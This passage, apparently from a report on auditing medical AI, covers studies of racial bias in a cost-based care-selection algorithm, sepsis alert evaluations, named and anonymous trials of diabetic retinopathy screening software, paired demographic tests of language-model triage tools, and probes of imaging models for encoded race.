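The sepsis studies measured accuracy well but could only suggest reasons for poor results. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used similar records to identify a cause. It examined the algorithm that Silcox and colleagues describe, which health systems and insurers used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing support and appointments. The industry estimated that tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

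The team worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers also had the insurance claims that the algorithm used as inputs, the patients' diagnoses and test results, and their later medical costs. Most importantly, they knew that the algorithm was trained to predict total medical spending in the coming year. It did not use race as an input.

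The researchers first compared Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, these patients should have been equally ill. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

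To estimate how this affected admission to the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Clinical judgment corrected little of the algorithm's error. Doctors could consider anyone above the 55th percentile for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced.

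The team then compared the scores with costs, and most of the gap disappeared. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The algorithm was predicting costs, as its developer had trained it to do. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the lower spending may be due to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust in dealings with doctors.

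The researchers then built three models of their own from the hospital's data. The models used the same method and again excluded race, but each was trained to predict a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
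| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was closer to the programme's purpose.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing this analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the manufacturer's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This experiment used past data, so it doesn't show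 how much any hospital's programme changed afterwards.

### Why the audit didn't need the weights

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias because they knew the label was cost and could compare it with a separate measure of illness, which was what the hospital cared about. The scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients. Any model that predicted cost accurately would therefore rank Black patients too low for their level of illness, whatever its weights were.

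The weights would have shown how the algorithm turned last year's claims into a cost estimate, but they could not have shown that cost was a poor measure of illness for Black patients, because that is a fact about American healthcare rather than the software. If Black patients had also cost much more than their scores predicted, the researchers would have had to look for a fault in the training data or the computation, and access to the model would have been far more useful.

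This audit therefore combined stored scores with a crucial piece of outside-the-box information. Without that information, the team could have measured the same gap in illness but would have had to guess the reason. The researchers had no confidentiality agreement or other formal relationship with the manufacturer, so no such tie prevented them from publishing the label. They could not release the patients' records, so they published their code with an artificial dataset that imitates the real one. Others can use these to check the method but need real records to confirm the result.

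The sepsis studies may have a similar problem. Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 so that a patient counted as a case only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If clinicians recognised sepsis less often in one group of patients, some of that group's cases would never be counted, and missing them would not lower the model's measured performance. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, which gives no sign of worse performance for Black patients, but an audit cannot detect unequal care if it uses that care to decide who had the disease.

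### When the alert changes the outcome

Once staff can see the alerts, the records no longer show what would have happened without them. If the model correctly flags a patient who is about to develop sepsis and early antibiotics prevent it, the audit counts the alert as a false alarm, which makes the model look worse. Other errors make it look better. For example, an alert for a patient with a fever and a failing kidney might persuade a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, those orders can cause the patient to be classified as a sepsis case, and the audit then counts the alert as a success even if the patient had no infection. An auditor with only the final counts cannot tell how often either error happened.

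A silent run like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids both errors, but it is easiest before a hospital starts using the model. Wong and colleagues considered a silent test of both versions ideal but not feasible, because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They instead checked the rate of sepsis, which had not changed after version 2 arrived. This check is helpful but not conclusive, because prevented cases and extra diagnoses could cancel each other out. The 2021 Michigan study left out stays in which an alert could have reached staff. That removes the effect of the alerts, but the remaining patients may differ from those for whom the hospital uses the model.

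### Who can do these studies, and what they can explain

Only customers have the scores, so regulators, journalists and patient groups cannot carry out such an audit without a hospital's cooperation. Most published tests come from large academic systems, which treat many of the sickest patients, for whom the sepsis model seems to work least well. The published results may therefore understate how well the model works at small community hospitals, although those hospitals are also less likely to have tuned the model or checked how their data feed into it.

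Even a test at nine hospitals can't replace a local one, because the four systems in the 2026 study needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

A poor result also has many possible causes. The billing-code label, the antibiotics input, the hospital's sicker patients or some combination of these could have caused version 1's score of 0.63 at Michigan. For version 2, Epic changed both the type of model and the label, and it let hospitals train the model on their own patients. Customers can see that version 2 works better, but they cannot tell from their stored scores which change made the difference.

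## Comparative trials of sealed commercial products

A hospital can use its stored scores to measure how well one product works on its patients, but not to compare that product with a rival it has no scores from. To compare products, researchers have to run them all on the same patients' data. Vendors rarely release their models' internals for this, but some will supply a sealed container, a packaged copy that researchers can run on their own server without seeing the code or weights.

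Many of these trials concern diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Early treatment can prevent or delay blindness, so screening programmes regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and trained graders check the images for damage. More than 20 companies sell software that can do some of this grading.

### Seven products without names

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans who attended eye screening in the Seattle and Atlanta areas between 2006 and 2018. Each algorithm had to decide which images showed referable disease, meaning damage serious enough to need a specialist. The researchers compared the results with the original human grades and, for a random sample of 7,379 images, with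 new grades, according to Retina Today.

Lu, Rajesh and colleagues report in *The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems* that the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. Among 1,000 people with referable disease, the least sensitive algorithm would miss 490 and the most sensitive 141. HCPLive reports that one algorithm was also worse than human screeners at finding proliferative retinopathy, the most severe stage. It quotes Aaron Lee, who led the study, calling the inconsistent results "alarming" because people were already using these products.

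The study did not reveal which result belonged to which product, because the vendors had asked for anonymity. In *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) compare the study to a trial that finds one cancer drug prolongs life but does not name the drug.

Anonymity probably made it easier for companies to take part, since a bad result would not cost them sales. In return, the public learned that products on the market differed widely and did worse than their vendors' tests had suggested. But a clinic that used one of the seven could not tell whether its software caught 86% of cases or 51%, and later researchers cannot check whether the worst product has improved. Anonymity is defensible in a first study meant to find out whether a problem exists, but it makes the results nearly useless to a buyer.

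### How the English trial worked

A later trial, at the North East London Diabetic Eye Screening Programme in England, published its results by product name. White patients made 32% of the screening visits, Black patients 17% and South Asian patients 39%. The researchers wanted to know whether software could do the first reading, so that human graders would need to review only the visits it flagged.

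Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024) set out the procedure in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*:

1. The researchers looked for products that had a CE mark or were about to get one. They found no open database to search, so they combined earlier studies, conference contacts and device databases with limited search functions. They invited 22 vendors in May 2022, and three more eligible vendors joined later.
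2. Each participating vendor signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that allowed it to use a set of sample images only for testing and required it to delete them afterwards. It then received 6,268 encrypted images from 1,000 earlier visits, without the human grades.
3. The vendor packed its software into a container that could read a list of images and write its answers to a file. If the vendor wished, the researchers signed an NDA covering the software.
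4. The researchers ran the container on the sample images and compared its answers with those the vendor had obtained on its own machines. If they differed, the vendor corrected the problem and sent a new copy.
5. Each container that passed this check then processed the main set of about 1.2 million images from 202,886 visits. It ran offline in a trusted research environment, a secured computing system at the hospital trust that hosts the screening programme.
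6. The hospital kept the human grades and patients' details in a separate place and never gave them to the vendors. The analysts used code numbers to match each product's answers to the grades.

The consistency check in step 4 made it hard for a vendor to blame a poor result on faulty installation, and it let the researchers be confident that they had run the software correctly. Withholding the grades prevented vendors from adjusting their products to match them.

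The check cannot establish that the container held the same software that customers use. A vendor could have submitted a newer model or one with a different threshold, and the answers on both machines would still have matched. The published list gives version numbers for only three of the eight products, so buyers of the other five would have to ask the vendor whether the version on sale is the one in the trial.

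Installation was slow, taking between 96 and 460 days from invitation to a verified, working copy. Preparing the software took vendors 121 days on average, and checking and repairing it took another 101. The software had to run offline to comply with health service rules on patient data. Several vendors had built their products for the cloud and struggled to adapt them, which led to repeated rounds of bug fixing.

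The fastest product processed all the images in 13.5 hours, while the slowest would have needed 105 days. The researchers cut the longest run to 15 days by running several copies of the software at once. Fajtl and colleagues recommend that future trials use a secured cloud environment, which they think would have avoided many of the problems.

### How many patients a fair comparison needs

The researchers wanted to measure how well each product detected proliferative retinopathy, the most serious and rarest form of the disease, in each ethnic group. It is present in about 0.5% to 1% of visits. In a group with few cases, one or two extra misses can make a product look much worse than it is.

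Fajtl and colleagues calculated how uncertain the results would be for different numbers of cases. The table shows some of their 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges of plausible values for a product's true sensitivity.

| Sensitivity in the sample | 600 cases | 300 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.3–92.3% | 86.0–93.2% | 82.4–95.1% |
| 96% | 94.1–97.4% | 93.1–97.9% | 90.0–98.9% |
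| 98% | 96.5–99.0% | 95.7–99.3% | 93.0–99.8% |

With 100,000 visits, the researchers expected 200 to 300 cases each among white and South Asian patients but only 100 to 150 among Black patients. Even if a product found 90% of cases in every group, the lower end of the interval could have differed between groups by up to 5 percentage points, so the researchers would have been much less sure that the product was safe for Black patients.

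With 200,000 visits, the researchers expected about 600 cases in each of the larger groups and 300 among Black patients. At a sensitivity of 96%, the lower ends of the intervals would then be 94.1% and 93.1%, within their target difference of at most one point. At a sensitivity of 90%, the difference would be 1.3 points, so the study would slightly miss the target for less sensitive products. The final data included 677 cases among white patients, 672 among South Asian patients and 374 among Black patients.

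The researchers called this target "equitable" precision. It ensures that the trial measures each group about equally well, but a product could still miss far more cases in one group than in another. The 2024 plan included statistical tests for such gaps in each product's results. The 2025 results paper instead examined graphs and summarised the differences, citing the large sample as the reason. Neither paper set a maximum acceptable gap in advance.

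### What the eight products caught and missed

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 201,438 visits with complete grades, of which 24,479 involved referable disease. The trial's *Supplementary appendix* (2025) gives the results for each group of patients. In the table, a false positive is a flagged visit in which human graders saw no retinopathy at all.

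| Product | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | False positive rate | Range by age group | Range by ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 56.4–78.8% | 60.0–63.2% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 17.3–46.4% | 23.2–36.2% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 34.7–61.0% | 46.6–54.2% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 6.7–25.7% | 12.0–15.8% |
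| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 18.9–63.2% | 32.5–50.3% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 3.1–18.8% | 7.8–11.6% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 2.6–7.7% | 2.6–6.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 10.4–35.4% | 11.5–27.4% |

All eight products detected proliferative disease at least as well as the human graders who read the images first. The graders had marked 95.8% of these cases for referral. The products' sensitivity varied more for mild retinopathy with maculopathy (damage near the centre of the retina), ranging from 79.5% to 98.3%. This group made up about three quarters of the referable cases.

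Choosing between the products means weighing graders' workload against missed cases. NEC's software flagged 74% of visits, which would have left human graders nearly 148,000 to read. MONA flagged 23%, or about 46,000 visits, but missed roughly 3,900 referable cases, compared with about 300 for NEC. In a programme that relied on the software's first reading, no human grader would have looked at those missed cases.

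The English programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease. Remidio was the only product that met both standards. Rudnicka and colleagues argue that lower specificity can be acceptable for software that does only the first reading, because a human checks every visit it flags. They also tested a rule that sends anyone with poor eyesight to a human grader regardless of the software's result. With that rule, all eight products exceeded 85% sensitivity. Among the 18,887 referable cases in people with better eyesight, each product missed between 5 and 24 that needed urgent referral.

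The sensitivities in the table exclude 5,622 visits in which human graders could not grade the images. More than four fifths of these visits were by people aged 60 or over. The programme sends patients with ungradable images for further review, so the software should normally flag them. EyeArt flagged 96% of these visits, but MONA flagged only 36% and reported no disease in the rest. MONA may have been able to read some images that people could not, but the trial had no reliable grades to check its results against.

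### Similar sensitivity, uneven false positives

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the products had "equitable performance across population subgroups". In AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025), Rudnicka said the products "work well across different ethnicities and age groups". The results for moderate-to-severe and proliferative retinopathy mostly support this, as each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, although the gaps reached seven points in older patients.

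The appendix reports some larger gaps between racial groups. Retmarker found 95.3% of cases of moderate-to-severe retinopathy without maculopathy in white patients but only 79.5% in Black patients, missing about 14 of 299 cases and 33 of 161, respectively. DRISTi had a smaller gap, with 96.7% and 86.3%. The gaps look much smaller in the main paper because it combines these cases with more numerous ones that also involved maculopathy, nearly all of which both products caught. With so many products and groups to compare, chance will produce some large differences, but Retmarker's confidence intervals for the two groups are far apart, so its gap deserves a follow-up study.

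The false positive rates are harder to reconcile with a general claim of equity. Within products, they varied by 0.5 to 44 percentage points between the groups the researchers compared. DRISTi had the largest gap. Among people with no visible retinopathy, it flagged 18.9% of those aged 30 to 44 and 63.2% of those aged 75 or over.

How much this matters depends on what happens after the software flags a visit. In the English plan, a human grader checks the images and clears the patient, so the main effect is extra work for the grader. A programme with many older patients would save less work than the overall figures suggest, but those patients would not need extra appointments. If a clinic without graders sent every flagged patient to a specialist, nearly two thirds of its healthy patients over 75 could have an unnecessary visit. The conclusion about equity is therefore reasonable for detecting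 serious disease under the English plan, but would not hold for every use of the same products.

Some of the false positives may also have been correct detections. A more senior grader checked only 10% of the visits in which the first human grader saw no retinopathy. If the first grader missed early damage that the software detected, the trial would usually have counted the software as wrong.

### Why the cause of the gaps is unknown

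Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that results were weaker in the oldest patients because of poor image quality, since cataracts and small pupils make the retina harder to photograph. This is plausible, because human graders also missed more cases in older people. Image quality may be the source of the difficulty, but it clearly affected the products differently. In the same patients over 75, MONA had a false positive rate of 7.7%, compared with 63.2% for DRISTi.

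The ethnic gaps are more puzzling because they are in opposite directions. Among patients without visible retinopathy, DRISTi wrongly flagged 50.3% of white patients and 32.6% of Black patients, while EyeArt wrongly flagged 23.2% and 36.2%, respectively. Both products analyzed the same photographs, so differences in the patients or cameras cannot fully explain the gaps.

Age explains little of the gap between DRISTi's false positive rates for white and Black patients. White patients in the trial were older on average, and DRISTi flags older people more often. But applying its false positive rate in each age group to the patients' ages gives expected rates of about 43% for white patients and 40% for Black patients, a gap of three points. The actual gap was almost 18 points. For EyeArt, the age difference should have led to more false positives among white patients, but they had fewer.

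The remaining explanations concern how the vendors built the products. One vendor may have trained its model on few images of darker retinas, or its software may adjust brightness in a way that suits some eyes better than others. The researchers could not see the training data or the intermediate steps in the containers, so they could measure the gaps precisely but not explain them. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias in the hospital algorithm because they knew that it predicted costs, but the researchers in the eye trial had no equally useful information about how each product was made.

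Part of the explanation might be available without the vendors' proprietary information. The trial counted a visit as positive if the software reported disease, could not assess the images or failed for a technical reason. The researchers had asked vendors to report disease separately from images that the software could not assess, but the published tables combine the two. If DRISTi mostly could not assess older patients' images, better photography might help, but if it mostly reported disease that was not there, the vendor would need to improve the model.

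The products' thresholds also complicate the comparison. NEC's high sensitivity and many false positives could mean that its model is poor at telling healthy eyes from diseased ones, or that NEC chose a cautious threshold. Six of the eight products had a second threshold intended for more severe disease. At that threshold, they produced fewer false positives but missed more referable disease. The researchers asked vendors for categories such as "disease indicated", not for the underlying scores. With the scores, they could have compared all the products at the same sensitivity.

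### Trials in Tanzania, Australia and radiology

Good results in London might not carry over to a country with different patients, cameras and staff. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a trial in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania, the first comparison of commercial products in an African population. The researchers identified 26 products. Four met the study's criteria and came from companies that agreed to take part and allowed open publication of the results. Graders from the English screening programme provided the reference grades for 2,068 photographs of 689 people.

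Tanzania has few eye specialists, as the International Centre for Eye Health explains in *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* (2025), so false positives could be a greater burden there than in London. A trial of this size can measure the false-positive rate fairly well, because most people who attend screening have no serious disease, but it is less informative about rare, severe disease. If 5% of the 689 people had proliferative retinopathy, the trial would include only about 34 cases, too few to compare men with women or younger patients with older ones.

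*A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) compares Google's ARDA, Thirona's RetCAD and EyRIS's SELENA+ at a mobile clinic in Australia's remote Pilbara region. The English researchers had invited the makers of all three products to join their trial, but none took part. Their absence from that trial therefore does not mean that they would refuse every comparison.

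Project AIR, a Dutch programme that tests commercial radiology software, compared products that detect lung nodules on chest X-rays or estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. Nine of 17 eligible products took part, according to van Leeuwen and colleagues in *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection and Bone Age Prediction* (2024). The nodule products analysed chest X-rays from 386 patients. Human readers, who read a random subset of 140, had an average AUC of 0.81. Four of the seven nodule products did better, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, and the other three showed no clear difference from the readers.

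The nodule comparison had one advantage over the eye trials, because a radiologist used CT scans to establish who had a nodule. CT shows the lungs in much more detail than an X-ray, so the researchers could tell when the software had found a nodule that human readers of the same X-ray had missed. In the English eye trial, the standard was the human reading of the photographs, which makes it difficult to show that any product is better than people.

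### Vendors that stay away

Seventeen of the 25 eligible vendors did not complete the English trial. Fajtl and colleagues list three reasons vendors gave for withdrawing: they lacked confidence that their product would do well on the London images, they could not deliver it within six months, or it did not report diabetic retinopathy specifically.

Lack of confidence is the most worrying reason for a vendor to stay out, because it suggests that the trial missed some of the products most likely to fail. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that other vendors might have stayed out for fear of poor results, and that the eight participants may have developed their software on patients similar to those in London. The eight products probably performed better than all 25 would have on average, but the size of the difference is unknown.

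The other two reasons are less suspicious. A small company might have a good product but no engineer available to rebuild it for an offline server. A product that detects several eye diseases together might be useful in a clinic but not fit this trial. A vendor's absence doesn't prove that its software is bad, though a buyer can reasonably ask the vendor why it did not take part.

The English trial shows that some vendors will accept named publication. Eight companies took part, compared with five in the anonymous American study. The eight had more to gain, since a good result could help them win business from a national screening programme. NEC already supplied the London programme's image-management software. A trial with no large buyer behind it might attract fewer companies.

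Sensitivity for referable disease was 51% to 86% in the American study and 84% to 99% in the later English one, but this difference does not show that the products improved. The studies had different patients, and companies chose whether to take part in each. The English trial also counted unreadable images as positive, which raises sensitivity. If the American study had named its products, researchers could at least have followed the same ones from one trial to the next.

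### Making a trial a condition of purchase

Cleland and colleagues, several of whom worked on the English trial, want independent comparisons to become normal before health services buy AI. They would include only companies that agree to be named in the published results, and would publish a list of every company invited and its response. They recommend that researchers register each trial and set the required performance in advance, as in drug trials, and that journals insist on naming the products. They also want policymakers and healthcare providers to recommend such trials when deciding what to buy.

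Vendors can refuse a recommendation to take part in a trial, but a national programme could buy only products that had completed one. This would greatly reduce self-selection, since a vendor that avoided the trial for fear of a poor result would lose the contract. The English screening programme, which had more than 2.2 million appointments in the year to March 2018, is large enough to try this. A single clinic has much less influence over vendors, but it could use the published results of a national trial.

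The main drawback is delay. If installation can take 460 days, a strict rule might exclude a new product that is better than any on the list. Small companies would find the engineering work hardest, so the rule could also reduce competition and leave the health service dependent on a few large vendors. Cleland and colleagues partly address this by proposing that researchers repeat the comparison as new products and versions appear. A permanent test server with a standard format for images and answers would also help, because vendors would not have to adapt their software for each trial.

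The purchase contract would need to specify the exact version and threshold used in the trial. Otherwise a vendor could pass with one model and install another, or update the product a month later. The programme could keep the sealed container and run each proposed update on the same images before accepting it. Because the vendor would never see the images or the human grades, it could not easily train the new version to pass the test.

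Even a compulsory trial would not show how software affects care once staff rely on it. The English researchers ran the products on old photographs that human graders had already assessed. In routine use, graders who know the software has flagged a visit might look harder for disease, or they might become careless if most flagged visits turn out to be healthy. A programme would still have to check samples of the visits the software cleared, because no human grader would otherwise notice a mistake.

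## Controlled tests: what queries show and what model internals add

The English eye-screening researchers could not explain the gaps they measured, partly because real patients differ from one another in many ways at once. They could not change a patient's ethnicity and keep everything else the same. If a product takes text, an auditor with query access can come close to this by changing one fact in a written case and resubmitting it.

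### A paired test, step by step

In a paired test, the auditor submits two versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as the patient's stated race, sex or income. If the answers differ consistently, that detail must be the cause.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) applied this method to ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. One case is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The writer is "a 36-year-old man" in one version and "a 36-year-old Black man" in another, with identical symptoms, history and test results. The message ends by asking for one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians had agreed that the right answer was D.

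The researchers also varied the patient's gender, whether the message included a remark playing down the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. Together with race, these factors have two values each and give 16 versions of the case, or eight pairs that differ only in race. ChatGPT Health chose C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, for 13 of the 16.

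Eight pairs are too few to reveal an effect of race, so the researchers pooled the 14 cases whose only correct answer was C or D. The product recommended too little urgency in 19 of the 112 messages that described the patient as Black and in 16 of the 112 that did not. After adjusting for differences between cases, the researchers estimated that the odds of this error were 1.96 times as high for patients described as Black, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 7.53. Because that interval runs from about half the odds to more than seven times the odds, the test found no significant racial bias but was too small to rule out a serious one.

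The messages never described anyone as white, so each pair compared a stated race with no stated race. If the answers had differed, the cause might have been the mention of race rather than the particular race.

A language model's answers to the same message can also vary, so some pairs will differ by chance. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs and the two answers differ in 50 of them. If the Black patient got the less urgent answer in 25 and the more urgent answer in the other 25, random variation could explain every difference. A split of 40 to 10 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

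A consistent difference may still be justified. A woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man does not, so a model that ignored sex would be worse. The auditor needs a clinical standard to decide which differences are justified.

### Larger tests with more labels

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* announced a much larger test by Omar and colleagues (2025). They gave nine language models, some proprietary and some open, 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case appeared in 32 versions, 31 with a social or demographic label and one without, and the models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

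*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that all nine models changed their recommendations depending on how the patient was labelled. They more often directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other groups. They were more likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients labelled as having high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences.

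The pattern of bias can vary by model and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compares three Chinese language models. Qwen, one of the three, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower. Auditors therefore learn little from one model about which groups another will treat differently.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) applied Omar and colleagues' method to OpenEvidence, a product that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of American doctors use every day. The study used 100 emergency cases and 20 sociodemographic labels. OpenEvidence's recommendations were consistent across labels for triage, tests and treatment, but not for mental health screening. It recommended screening in 9% of responses for cases with no label, 22% to 24% for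 transgender patients, 47% for Black transgender women and 78% to 87% for unhoused patients.

Some of this extra screening might be defensible, since mental illness is more common among homeless people. But a doctor who asks about chest pain and gets a suggestion to assess the patient's mental health may spend less time on the heart. The test shows that the label had a large effect on the answers, but not how much screening would have been right.

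Paired tests also depend on the auditor choosing the right detail to change. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) notes that research has rarely examined hidden bias from proxy variables, details that stand in for an unstated characteristic. A postcode or insurance type can be a proxy for race. The cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited without its weights did not use race as an input. If they had only switched each patient's race, every score would have stayed the same and the algorithm would have looked fair.

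### How the question changes the answer

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency messages (51.6%), recommending less urgent care than the physicians had. The 64 messages came from only two scenarios, the asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis, each written with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such errors in 128 other messages about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other classic emergencies.

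In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the question's format affected the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told the product to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of the same cases to six general-purpose models in four formats. The table shows their results for the four emergency cases.

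| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

Every error in the 50% row was a recommendation scored as C. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. Two of the six models also converted the free-text answers to letters, and they often scored this advice as C. When asked for a letter instead, the models chose D every time. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered C appropriate for some of these cases, so part of the error rate reflects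 disagreement among doctors about the right answer.

This shows that an auditor should ask questions in the form that patients or clinicians use. That usually means letting the model ask follow-up questions, since 37% of the free-text answers included a question for the patient. The result does not clear ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not test because OpenAI did not offer it in their region.

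### Repeating a test after the model changes

Ramaswamy and colleagues sent their messages between 9 and 11 January 2026 through the ChatGPT Health website, where users could not choose the model version. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) acknowledges that the study assessed the product at a single point in time and that updates may change its performance. Anyone can resend the same messages, but if under-triage fell from 52% to 20%, nobody outside OpenAI could easily tell whether the product had improved or the first result was unusual.

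Results from open models are easier to repeat. Another team can download the weights that Omar and colleagues tested and run the same cases with the same settings. Tests of a proprietary model can be repeated only while the company keeps that version available. Tests of OpenEvidence may be even harder to repeat, because its answers could change when new medical papers appear, even if the language model stays the same.

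A fixed set of cases remains useful after the old model is gone, because a new model can be tested on the same cases and questions. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) ran 500 emergency cases through OpenAI's GPT-5 with 32 labels and an unlabelled version. It found no improvement over the earlier GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures.

Saving the answers also helps. Fraile Navarro and colleagues published their prompts, the models' raw answers and the scores, so a critic can rescore an answer after the company retires the model. They expect the percentages to go out of date but the effect of format to last. But even the direction of that effect may not be stable. Patient-style messages and free-text answers raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points in their first study, which used different cases, and lowered it by 3.1 points in their second.

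### Race in medical images

A chest X-ray has no word "Black" for an auditor to edit, but the image may still contain information about race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

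The researchers looked for an obvious explanation but found none. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while breast density and the pattern of disease each reached 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the researchers filtered out much of the detail in the images.

These networks learned to predict race because the researchers trained them to. A commercial product trained to find pneumonia might ignore the same information. To investigate that, an auditor needs to look inside the product's model.

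### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that an auditor trains to predict something from another model's activations. To probe a pneumonia detector for race, the auditor would feed it several thousand X-rays from patients whose race is on record and save the activations from one of its layers. The auditor would then train a simple classifier to predict race from those activations and test it on different patients. The detector's weights stay fixed. If the classifier predicts race well, the detector's activations encode race.

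That result does not establish that race affects the diagnosis. Imagine a layer that produces just two numbers for each patient. The first, *x*, rises with the cloudiness of the lungs, and the second, *r*, is 1 for Black patients and 0 for white patients. Two detectors could use this layer differently:

- Detector 1: pneumonia score = 3*x* + 0*r*
- Detector 2: pneumonia score = 3*x* + 0.5*r*

A probe would predict race perfectly in both detectors, but only detector 2 uses it, adding half a point to every Black patient's score. An auditor could tell them apart by changing *r* and watching the score. In a real network, information about race may be spread over hundreds of activations that also carry information about disease, so changing only the race information is much harder.

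A probe that fails to detect race is also inconclusive, because race might be encoded in another layer or in a pattern too complex for a simple classifier.

Glocker and colleagues (2023) tested a disease detector on two public collections of chest X-rays, in work first released as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021). They found that its true and false positive rates differed by race and sex. Part of the difference disappeared when they rebalanced the test patients to correct for group differences, including how common disease was. They also concluded that retraining part of a disease detector to predict race, which is much like probing it, cannot on its own establish whether the detector uses race. They recommend combining rebalanced tests with models trained on several tasks and direct inspection of the internal features.

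### Fairness at a new hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on chest X-rays, skin images and eye images, and concluded that the models did use demographic information as a shortcut to a diagnosis. They could reduce the resulting gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the corrected models were not reliably the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information were often fairer there, so measuring encoded race can help in choosing a model for use on new data.

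A hospital should therefore be wary of a vendor's claim to have removed a bias if the vendor tested the model only on its original data. A probe might help a hospital that has no local results yet choose between two models. But Yang and colleagues describe a tendency across many models, and a model that encodes race strongly could still be fair at a given hospital. Once the hospital has enough cases of its own, it can measure the missed cases in each group directly.

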